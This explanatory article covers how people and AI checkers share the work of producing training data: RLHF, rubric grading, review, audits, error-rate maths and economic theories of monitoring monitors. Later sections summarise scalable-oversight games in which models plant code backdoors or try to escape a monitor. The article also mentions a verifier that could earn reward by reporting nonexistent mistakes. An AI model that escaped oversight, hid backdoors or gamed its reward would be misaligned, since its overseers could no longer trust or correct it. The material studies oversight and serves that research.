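# People supervising AI to produce training data for other AI systems

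## How people and AI share the work of producing training data

Training data is the material a machine learning system learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, most of it is raw text such as web pages, books and computer code. In a stage called pretraining, the model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in this text, which doesn't require anyone to judge individual documents. The model can then continue text fluently. Coyne points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that this includes the harmful and biased kinds of text it learned from.

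A further round of training, called post-training, turns the model into a usable assistant. It requires much less data, assembled more deliberately: questions with good answers, labels, and comparisons between answers. Developers who want more capable models increasingly focus on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report.

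People used to write or rate nearly all post-training data by hand. AI systems now draft and grade much of it, and people have moved to other steps in the process. A chain is a sequence of steps in which AI systems and people draft, check and select data that later trains a model. An item is one unit of data passing through the chain, such as a question with its answer.

### Training after the raw text

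*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the language model toward higher-scoring answers. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

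A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Only the differences between scores matter. If answer A scores *d* points above answer B, the model predicts that a person would prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% at a gap of one point, and about 88% at two. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings that people gave. The reward model can then grade any number of answers without human involvement. In the last step of the InstructGPT recipe, it graded answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. So even in the classic form of human feedback training, people's rankings affect the trained model through an AI grader.

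A rubric helps explain why an answer scored well, which a single number cannot do. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging performance on several dimensions. An AI checker (an AI system that grades, criticises or filters another model's output) can apply a rubric one criterion at a time. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model answer yes or no to each criterion and gave each criterion a weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small working example with 402 prompts and about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria for each. A Google model checked the answers, and its score served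 as the training signal for a small open model.

### One item on its way through a chain

In this constructed example, with invented numbers, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later takes 20% off the new price. The coat now costs 96 euros, and the problem asks for the original price. A drafting model, the AI system that writes the item, reasons that the two changes together lower the price by 4%, that 4% of 96 is about 4, and that the coat therefore cost 96 + 4 = 100 euros. The answer is right, but the middle step is wrong because the 4% is a share of the original price, not of the 96 euros. Rounding 3.84 to 4 hides the error.

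The AI checker grades the solution against a rubric with three criteria: the final answer is correct (weight 1.0), every step follows from what came before (0.7), and the answer names the currency (0.3). A careful grader would fail the solution on its steps and award 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. If the checker instead treats "about 4" as harmless rounding and passes all three criteria, the score is 1.0. The problem, solution and score then go to a human reviewer, a person who accepts, corrects or rejects items that AI has drafted or graded. If she only works out the problem herself, she divides 96 by 0.96, gets 100, sees that the answers match and may well accept the item. If she reads the solution line by line, she catches the mistake with the 4% and rewrites the step.

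An auditor then checks a sample of the reviewed items. If the auditor checks one item in twenty, a faulty item that the reviewer accepted has a 95% chance of entering the training set, where it becomes an example to imitate. Given the same problem with a price of 960 euros, a later model that has learned the error will add 38.40 and answer 998.40 instead of 1,000.

An automatic check of the final answer would not have helped. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning behind an answer.

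*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a theorem-proving model of the same name. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model draft proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, and 0 for a broken one. The team then trained an AI verifier to reproduce those scores, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'. The verifier could still earn the full reward if it gave the right score but reported a mistake that did not exist. So the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the mistakes in the verifier's reports were real.

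### Four jobs for people

When people and AI produce training data together, people can do four jobs: writing the rules, checking every item, settling the items on which the AI checker reports low confidence, and auditing a sample. Many projects combine two or more of these. The jobs differ in which items a person sees, which affects the errors that person can catch.

Someone who writes the rules leaves the drafting, grading and selecting to AI. She can see the wording of her rules and any examples she asks for, but not the thousands of small interpretations that decide which items pass. For example, a checker applying the rule "every step follows" has to decide whether "about 4" meets it. Rubrics are written in ordinary language, and Shan and Shao stress that their wording and even their layout can change the scores a checker gives.

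Models can also write the grading rules. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models use reference answers to draft 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. In a medical comparison, model-written rubrics trained a model about as well as human-written ones. People then contribute at most the reference answers, which a stronger model may also have written.

A person who checks every item an AI drafts, and perhaps grades, can still miss its mistakes. The person sees each item in full, but usually next to the AI's verdict. A suggestion that people see first pulls their later judgement toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so several reviewers who start from the same suggestion can share its mistake. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems that plan workflows, used this arrangement for an evaluation. GPT-6 Astra Pro,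 an OpenAI model, labelled 60 cases, and three reviewers each checked all 60 separately with a reference workflow at hand. None of them changed a label. The labels may all be correct, but the paper rightly reports the result as confirmation and expressly not as independent agreement, since the reviewers started from the model's labels.

Designers differ in what else they show the reviewer. The annotators for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on single steps of model-written maths solutions. They showed their labellers the correct final answer but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them toward one route. Seeing the final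 answer can clear up a labeller's own misunderstanding, but it would also have reassured the reviewer of the coat problem.

Lightman and colleagues also checked the labellers. First, each labeller worked through 30 questions on which the researchers had already marked the bad steps, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time went on to the main phase. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more of these pre-marked problems at random into each round of work.

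Checking everything is expensive, so many chains route some items to people and leave the rest to the AI checker, usually according to the checker's confidence. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the data, another estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the most suspicious items up to a fixed budget. In the labelling tests of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), the labelling model outputs an estimate of how likely its own label is to be correct, and a human label replaces the model's whenever the method sends an item to a person.

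The person in this job sees hard cases but not the mistakes that the AI made with high confidence, so they would miss the coat problem, which had a score of 1.0. Both papers also count any disagreement with the human label as an error, and Lin and colleagues say they assume human labels are true in most if not all cases. The papers' measurements therefore cannot detect cases where the person was wrong and the model was right.

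Lightman and colleagues instead sent people their current AI checker's confident mistakes, meaning the solutions that it rated highest but that reached a wrong answer. This works only where something outside the checker, here an answer key, exposes the mistake. It still misses wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

An auditor sees fewer items than a reviewer, but a random sample includes confident mistakes in proportion to how often they occur. For *PRO-Step* (2026), an open model, QwQ-32B, labelled the individual steps of an AI system that searches for documents before it answers. The research team then labelled 50 of these records by the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the step labels. A further audit by a frontier model measured agreement for each kind of step using kappa, on which 0 means chance level and 1 means full agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps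 that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure for reasoning to the subjectivity of the task and notes that reasoning made up only 10% of the audit. Even so, a single overall percentage would have hidden how little the two models agreed on reasoning steps.

An audit measures the rate of disagreement between people and AI in a sample, but it doesn't show which side was wrong or correct any items outside the sample. Audits may be most useful alongside routing, to check the items that aren't sent to people. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes such a combination for evaluation data on clinical trials, in which human experts review the items on which an AI adjudicator has low confidence, plus a random sample to check the adjudicator itself.

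### From human raters to AI raters

People rated video clips of robots and games before they rated chatbot answers on a large scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A reward model learned from the choices, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The method already included a form of routing, in which several reward models judged each pair and people received the pairs on which the models differed most, although this made the results worse in some tasks. Raters could also be misled by what the camera showed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that moved its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added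 thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. By the time Ouyang and colleagues used the same idea on language models in 2022, rating had become an industry. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that some labellers in Kenya did not know which company was behind their platform or what their labels would train.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human raters with a model for judging harm. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote 16 short principles about harm, which they say they chose ad hoc. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using a randomly drawn principle, and a model was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared 182,831 pairs of answers, picking the less harmful one in each under a principle. The reward model was trained on these choices and on 135,296 human comparisons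 of helpfulness. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and crowdworkers found the resulting assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues wanted to replace tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to take in, with a short list that anyone could read, but they warned that more automation might also obscure decisions. Some effects of the principles appeared only after training. Overtrained models added stock phrases of comfort to their answers, and the team reworded principles in response. Rubrics have since extended this division of labour to individual prompts, because a rubric can hold criteria for a single request, while a constitution holds general rules for all of them. An AI checker applies either. Shan and Shao's survey covers systems from Constitutional AI to those that revise their own rubrics during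 training.

### The last check

The reviewer can catch errors that the AI checker missed, and the auditor can catch errors that the reviewer missed, but nobody checks the auditor. Adding a second auditor to check the first would still leave the second unchecked.

In the DeepSeekMath-V2 chain, the top supervisor was a model, the meta-verifier. Experts scored proofs to train the verifier, and scored the verifier's reports to train the meta-verifier. For each new proof, the system then ran many verifications and used votes from the meta-verifier to check every report of a mistake. It labelled the proof if enough reports held up or if no valid objection appeared, and otherwise discarded it or sent it to experts. Shao and colleagues write that this procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement. They also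 report that the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier, whose scores the verifier had been trained to raise.

When a person is the top supervisor, there must be a reason to rely on that person's verdict, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. First, raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers may then overrule the raters at will, and items with known answers are the natural way to test them. This doesn't test the designers. In Lightman and colleagues' project, the 75% bar was for agreement with the researchers' own marks, and nobody set a bar for the researchers. Second, raters may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. On matters of fact, their expertise counts, and agreement among them is a reasonable sign of truth. Third, raters may have authority, as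 a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Disagreement among them is then not a defect, and there is no answer key to check them against.

The chain's records can be exactly the same for a flawed solution as for a sound one, even on a factual question like the coat problem, which should be easy to check. If the auditor draws that problem, divides 96 by 0.96, gets 100 and moves on, the records will show a full score from the AI checker, an acceptance from the reviewer and a clean audit.

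## Theory of how errors pass through a chain of checkers

One can calculate how many faulty items a chain of checkers lets through from how often the drafts are wrong, how many wrong items each checker catches, and how many right ones each checker rejects by mistake. In practice nobody knows all of these numbers, so much of the theory concerns ways to estimate them or do without them.

### Two checks on 10,000 items

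In another constructed example, a drafting model writes 10,000 items and gets 2,000 of them wrong. An AI checker catches 80% of the wrong items and rejects 5% of the right ones, which leaves 400 wrong items among 8,000. A human reviewer reads all 8,000 and discards whatever she thinks is wrong, including 5% of the right items. The quality of the final data depends on how many of the 400 she catches. The table compares a reviewer who catches 70% of them with one who tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the AI checker and catches 20%.

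| Stage | Wrong items | Right items | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| After the AI checker | 400 | 7,600 | 5% |
| After a reviewer who catches 70% | 120 | 7,220 | 1.6% |
| After a reviewer who catches 20% | 320 | 7,220 | 4.2% |

The general formula is simplest in odds, the number of wrong items for each right one. Let *w* be the share of drafts that are wrong. Checker number *i* catches a share *cᵢ* of the wrong items that reach it and rejects a share *rᵢ* of the right ones. After *n* checks the odds are

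w/(1 − w) × (1 − c₁)/(1 − r₁) × … × (1 − cₙ)/(1 − rₙ)

and the share of wrong items is the odds divided by one plus the odds. For the better reviewer this gives 0.25 × 0.2/0.95 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.0166, which is a share of 1.6%.

A check improves the data only if it catches a larger share of the wrong items than it rejects of the right ones. Suppose the batch with 4.2% wrong items goes to another reviewer, who has the same blind spots as the previous one and catches none of the 320 remaining errors. The extra check costs money and raises the share of wrong items to about 4.5%, because the reviewer still rejects 5% of the right ones.

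The formula holds whether or not the checkers make the same mistakes, but only if *c₂* is the reviewer's catch rate on the drafts the AI checker let through. A project is more likely to know her catch rate on drafts in general, which can be very different. Suppose she reviews the original 10,000 drafts alone and catches 1,400 of the 2,000 wrong ones, or 70%. If her misses are unrelated to the AI checker's, she will also catch 70% of the 400 errors it leaves behind. But if the AI checker also catches 1,320 of the 1,400 errors she finds, she will catch only 80 of those 400, and her catch rate in the chain will be 20%.

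Statisticians express the overlap as a correlation. If two checkers miss shares *m₁* and *m₂* of all wrong items, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If an AI checker misses 20% of wrong items and a human reviewer independently misses 30%, both miss 6%, or 120 of 2,000. If their misses have a correlation of about 0.55, both miss 16%, or 320. Most of the benefit of the second check therefore comes from its independence. A reviewer who catches only half of all wrong items, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI checker's, would leave 200 errors. That is fewer than the 320 left by the reviewer who catches 70% but tends to miss the same items as the AI checker.

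There are good reasons to doubt that checkers in real chains make errors independently. Some items are hard for everybody. Anchoring may pull a reviewer toward the AI's verdict, and an AI checker may have learned from much of the same text as the drafting model. The strength of these effects has to be measured in experiments on people and AI checkers.

### What a clean audit proves

An audit of the finished data estimates its error rate directly, without using the checkers' catch rates. Suppose an auditor draws 300 items at random and finds no errors. If a share *p* of the data is wrong and the auditor recognises every error, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so the audit gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate with 95% confidence.

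For other sample sizes the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so an auditor who wants a bound of 0.1% needs to check about 3,000 items and find no errors. The bound hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a large collection takes little more work to audit than a small one. But a bound of 1% on a million items still allows up to 10,000 errors.

A good auditor can easily tell the two batches in the table apart by checking a random sample of each. In 300 items, she would expect to find about 5 errors in the better batch and 13 in the worse one, and the chance of finding none in the better batch is under 1%.

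If an auditor checks 300 randomly drawn items and finds no errors, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but only if she recognises every error. If she recognises only half of them, she finds errors at half the true rate p, so the chance of a clean audit is (1 − p/2)³⁰⁰ and the bound rises to about 2%. In general, the bound is 3 divided by the product of the number of items and the share of errors she can recognise. The audit's results don't reveal that share, and neither does drawing more items. If she can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, she will find none of it in a sample of any size.

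The bound also applies only to the average error rate over the whole dataset. If a tenth of the items concern tax law, about 30 of the 300 sampled items will. Thirty clean items bound the error rate in tax law at only about 9.5%, so a dataset can pass the audit despite a high error rate in one subject.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When no answer key exists, one can still compare checkers with each other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from a medical problem in which several observers record the same facts about a patient, any of them may be mistaken, and nobody has the true answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rate from the records alone.

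A simplified case with three checkers shows how this is possible. Each checker marks every item as right or wrong, is equally accurate on both kinds, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two checkers agree when both are correct or both are mistaken. If their accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, they agree on a share a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the items. Rearranged, this becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

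Three checkers form three pairs, which give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, so the accuracies can be calculated without knowing any of the correct answers. For example, suppose checkers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve checker 1 and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so checker 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for checker 2 and 70% for checker 3.

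The full model allows more than two labels and lets each checker have a separate error rate for every true label. Estimation commonly starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and measuring each checker against it. The error rates then give a better estimate of the truth, which gives better error rates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Dawid and Skene call this method "slow but sure".

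Estimates of each annotator's error rates can overturn a majority vote. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case where 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item category 1 and a third labels it category 2. The first two put category 2 items into category 1 40% and 30% of the time, while the third does so 20% of the time. For category 1, the model multiplies 0.2 by the chances of seeing these three labels, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1, and gets 0.00975. For category 2, it multiplies 0.8 by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 and gets 0.0768. The item therefore has an 89% probability of belonging to category 2. When Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels of word meanings, with up to 25 labels per item, it gave a confident answer for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly.

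The method requires assuming that most checkers do better than chance. In the three-checker example, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, because people who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as people who are usually right. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly note that if too many annotators deliberately answer wrongly, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

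Shared errors are a more ordinary threat, and they do more damage than one might expect. Suppose checkers 1 and 2 are copies of one AI checker that is 70% accurate, and they always give the same verdict. Checker 3 is a person who is 90% accurate and errs independently, so she agrees with each copy on 66% of items. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 66% for the person, because the method treats the copies' agreement as evidence that they are right. A chain that weights its checkers by these estimates would accept the copies' verdicts even when they are wrong.

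Milder versions occur among people. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, and so agreed on their errors more often than chance would predict. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that agreement shows at most that a measurement can be repeated. Annotators may all misread a concept in the same way, or reach the same wrong result by following an unclear instruction. Several interviewees knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected it.

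### Who monitors the monitor

Economists have studied the problem of the unchecked checker in firms. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described teams whose members can shirk because nobody can tell who contributed what. A firm can hire a monitor to watch them, but they asked who would monitor the monitor. Much of their answer was to make the monitor an owner who keeps whatever is left after everyone else is paid, so that shirking costs the monitor money. A company that trains a model on its own data has a similar incentive to check the data, since bad data makes its model worse. But that incentive is weak for errors that the company's tests never detect.

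Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that guards could be trusted to watch over wives. If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends, and as Hurwicz remarks, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". His framework distinguishes the moves that the rules allow from the moves that people can actually make, including cheating. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than complying, which may hold without another guard at every level.

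*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a single monitor a reason to do the job even when watching takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. The working-paper version (Rahman, 2009) opens with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Some nights Ann secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. If Bob doesn't count, he doesn't know which report will earn him his wage.

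Rahman's next example, with a worker and a monitor, shows how large the payments must be. In the case of the till, suppose that counting takes Bob effort worth 10 euros and that Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays 100 euros for a correct report of a mismatch and about 11 euros for a correct report that all is well. If Bob always reports a mismatch without looking, he earns 100 euros one night in ten, or an average of 10 euros a night. Always reporting that all is well also earns him an average of 10. If he counts, he is right every night and averages 20, which leaves him 10 after the effort. Counting is then worth the same to him as guessing, and a slightly larger reward makes it the better choice. Ann can test him as rarely as she likes if she raises the reward for catching a test in proportion.

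The same reasoning lets Rahman conclude that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor". Payments can discourage any shirking by the monitor that leaves a trace in the reports, and shirking that leaves no trace does no harm, because the reports still detect cheating by others just as well. Rahman points to real tests of this kind, such as covert tests of airport security screeners and police sending young people into bars to see whether bartenders ask for identification. He also notes that the scheme fails if the monitor and the worker talk to each other, because the worker may then know whether a test is under way.

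Known-answer items, such as the pre-marked maths problems in Lightman and colleagues' project, are much like Ann's secret withdrawals. But Rahman models firms and institutions in which people respond to pay and could do the job if they tried, and a data chain differs from these in several ways.

In the model, Ann knows what Bob should find every night, because nobody else steals when the scheme works. The designers of a data chain know the right verdict only on the items they planted, and many of the other items are wrong. If they copied Ann's rule and paid reviewers for accepting unplanted items, they would punish reviewers for catching real errors. They can reward accuracy only on the planted items, so those must look like the rest.

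Bob will also find the mismatch if he counts, but a reviewer can read a proof carefully and still miss the faulty step, and a larger reward won't help her find it. Planted tests can make checkers try harder, but if they lack the skill, the tests can only measure how much they lack.

The planted errors determine what the test measures. Ann can plant the event that worries her, a missing sum of money, but designers can plant only errors they already recognise. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that known-answer items which don't represent the underlying concept will systematically miss problems. In the example with 10,000 items, if the designers plant wrong items drawn from the raw drafts, the reviewer who shares the AI checker's blind spots scores 70%, the same as an independent reviewer. To reveal her blind spots, they would have to plant errors that the AI checker had let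 through, and they would need some other way to find those errors.

Small tests also give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer gets 80 of 100 known-answer items right, the usual 95% formula gives a range of about 72% to 88% for their true accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter give 74% to 86% for the same case, which seems too narrow.

### When each checked model becomes the next checker

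In some chains, a model that passes inspection goes on to inspect others. Researchers have proposed this as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. A trusted weaker model checks a stronger one, which is then trusted to check a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work.

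They treat each check as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, the Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, the scoring system from chess, and the Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the two ratings in that particular game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Skill in the game depends in turn on general ability, for which Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assume that game skill stays flat below some level of general ability, rises in a straight line above it, and flattens out again once a player can't improve further.

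Nested oversight splits the distance between the first Guard and the final system into *n* equal steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 66% of the time. Every added step is another opportunity to fail. When checkers filter data, by contrast, an error reaches the training set only if every checker misses it, so the miss rates multiply and each useful check reduces the number of errors that get through.

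Smaller steps are easier, however, because the Guard is closer to its opponent's level. Suppose both sides' game skill rises one point for each point of general ability, and the final system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. The formula then gives a success rate of about 15% for a single check, 18% for two steps and 16% for three. Two steps are best, but they still fail more than four times in five. If the overseen system has the advantage at equal general ability, one step is best.

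To get realistic slopes, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a planted fault. In Wargames, a monitor at an imaginary company tries to stop an AI from escaping, and another model narrates the outcome. Overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code the attackers gained more, mainly because more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

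With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances fall further for larger gaps. A Debate judge who flips a coin is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The other figures are not far above 9%, which would be the chance of success in a single game if skill at the game rose point for point with general ability.

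These numbers are calculated from single games, since Engels and colleagues did not run a chain of several steps. They point out that the steps may depend on each other, which could make errors accumulate or partly cancel. The models also cheated because their instructions told them to, and talking about escape in a wargame is different from escaping. For data chains, the results are probably too pessimistic in that a drafting model that miscalculates the price of a coat isn't trying to fool anyone. They may also be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a system that passes its check makes a sound Guard for the next step. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a checked model has the same blind spots as the model before it.

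The process may also have to run again for each new generation of models. If each round fails with probability *p*, and one failure is enough to lose control permanently, the chance of still being safe after *k* rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance falls to one half after 69 rounds at a failure rate of 1%, and after about seven rounds at 10%.

### Where the regress can stop

A chain of checkers ends most securely in a fact that no checker decides. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, so the rule needs no guard. For training data, the nearest equivalents are a test that runs a piece of code or a program that verifies a formal proof. Fatigue and a reviewer's blind spots don't affect them, but their coverage is limited. Tests check only the cases that somebody wrote down, and an answer key would have passed the faulty solution to the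 coat problem. Harvey and colleagues add that a project with the true answer for every item wouldn't need annotators.

Checkers can also watch each other. Hurwicz imagines a circle in which guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This needs no top level, but it works only if watching makes the guards behave truthfully. The economist Bruno Strulovici, who studies corruption among monitors, objects that guards in such a circle have indirect power over the people who watch them and can easily collude. Even without colluding, checkers with a common blind spot confirm one another's mistakes, and the equations for estimating accuracy then give them high scores.

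Planted tests replace the last checker with a tester who knows the answer. The check then depends on the tester's honesty and knowledge. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting. The officials had selfish reasons to act, since the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame. A data company has a similar interest in testing its contractors, but less interest in testing the answer key its own staff wrote.

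Adding endless levels of honest-looking checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Strulovici (2021) proves this in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* for a chain of self-interested monitors, each of whom investigates the one before. Investigating takes effort and sometimes misses wrongdoing, and a monitor who finds it can offer to hide it for a bribe.

To prevent bribery, a monitor's reward for reporting must be at least as large as the fine the accused would pay to avoid. To prevent invented accusations, the fine for a false report must be larger than the reward for making one, because some false reports go undetected. If a false accuser gets caught half the time, the fine must be at least twice the reward. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that fine, so the amounts double at every link, and a reward of 100 euros grows to more than 100,000 after ten links.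 If there is any limit on rewards, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully. Strulovici concludes that, under these assumptions, no one guards the guardians.

We should drop the assumption that everybody is selfish. Strulovici takes the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. Hurwicz believed that some people won't be corrupted, and called those who also have the power to keep others in line intervenors. He says well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. He also argued that voters can act as a last guard, since they can remove officials who fail to supervise. Users of a trained model have a little of that power because they can switch to a competitor, but they must first notice that the model's answers are bad.

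An auditor in a data chain must be able to recognise errors as well as report them honestly. Suppose the batch with 4.2% errors goes to an auditor who reports every error she finds but shares most of the chain's blind spots, and so recognises only one error in twenty. If she checks 300 items, there is about a 53% chance that she will find no errors and truthfully report a clean sample.

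## Experiments on people checking AI answers for correctness

The catch rates in the worked examples so far are invented, but researchers can measure real ones. They take AI answers that an expert or an answer key has already marked right or wrong, ask people to judge them, and count the correct judgements. Many of these experiments also give people AI help. The help lowers the count when people over-rely on it, meaning they accept the AI's judgement where they would have done better without it.

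### Sending the doubtful items to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with special training in fact-checking had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct label.

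The AI checker, a version of the Gemini 1.5 Pro model, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotes, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict, so it lay between 50% and 100%. This measure worked fairly well, since the checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

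The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The team also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to check the same sentences without the AI's help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average. About five people rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix gives 84.7% for the same round of ratings. The AI did better overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

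Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and used the people's majority verdict on these 280. In a later run, people also saw the AI's search results and quotes, but not its reasoning or verdict, and their majority verdict was correct on 84.5% of the 280. The table shows how many sentences ended up with the correct label. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by one or two.

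| Sentences | Total | AI alone | People judge the doubtful ones | People judge them with the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |
| Accuracy | | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.3% |

Routing items to people raises overall accuracy by the share of items routed multiplied by the difference in accuracy on those items. The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate on them, so the overall gain is 1.6 points. When people had the AI's evidence, they were 24 points more accurate, so the gain is 3.5 points.

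People did worse than the AI when they judged everything, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an AI system gives the right label to a share *a* of items that have two possible labels, and a person then replaces its labels with her own. If she overturns a share *c* of the wrong labels and a share *r* of the right ones, the new accuracy is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c. This is higher than *a* only if

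c/r > a/(1 − a)

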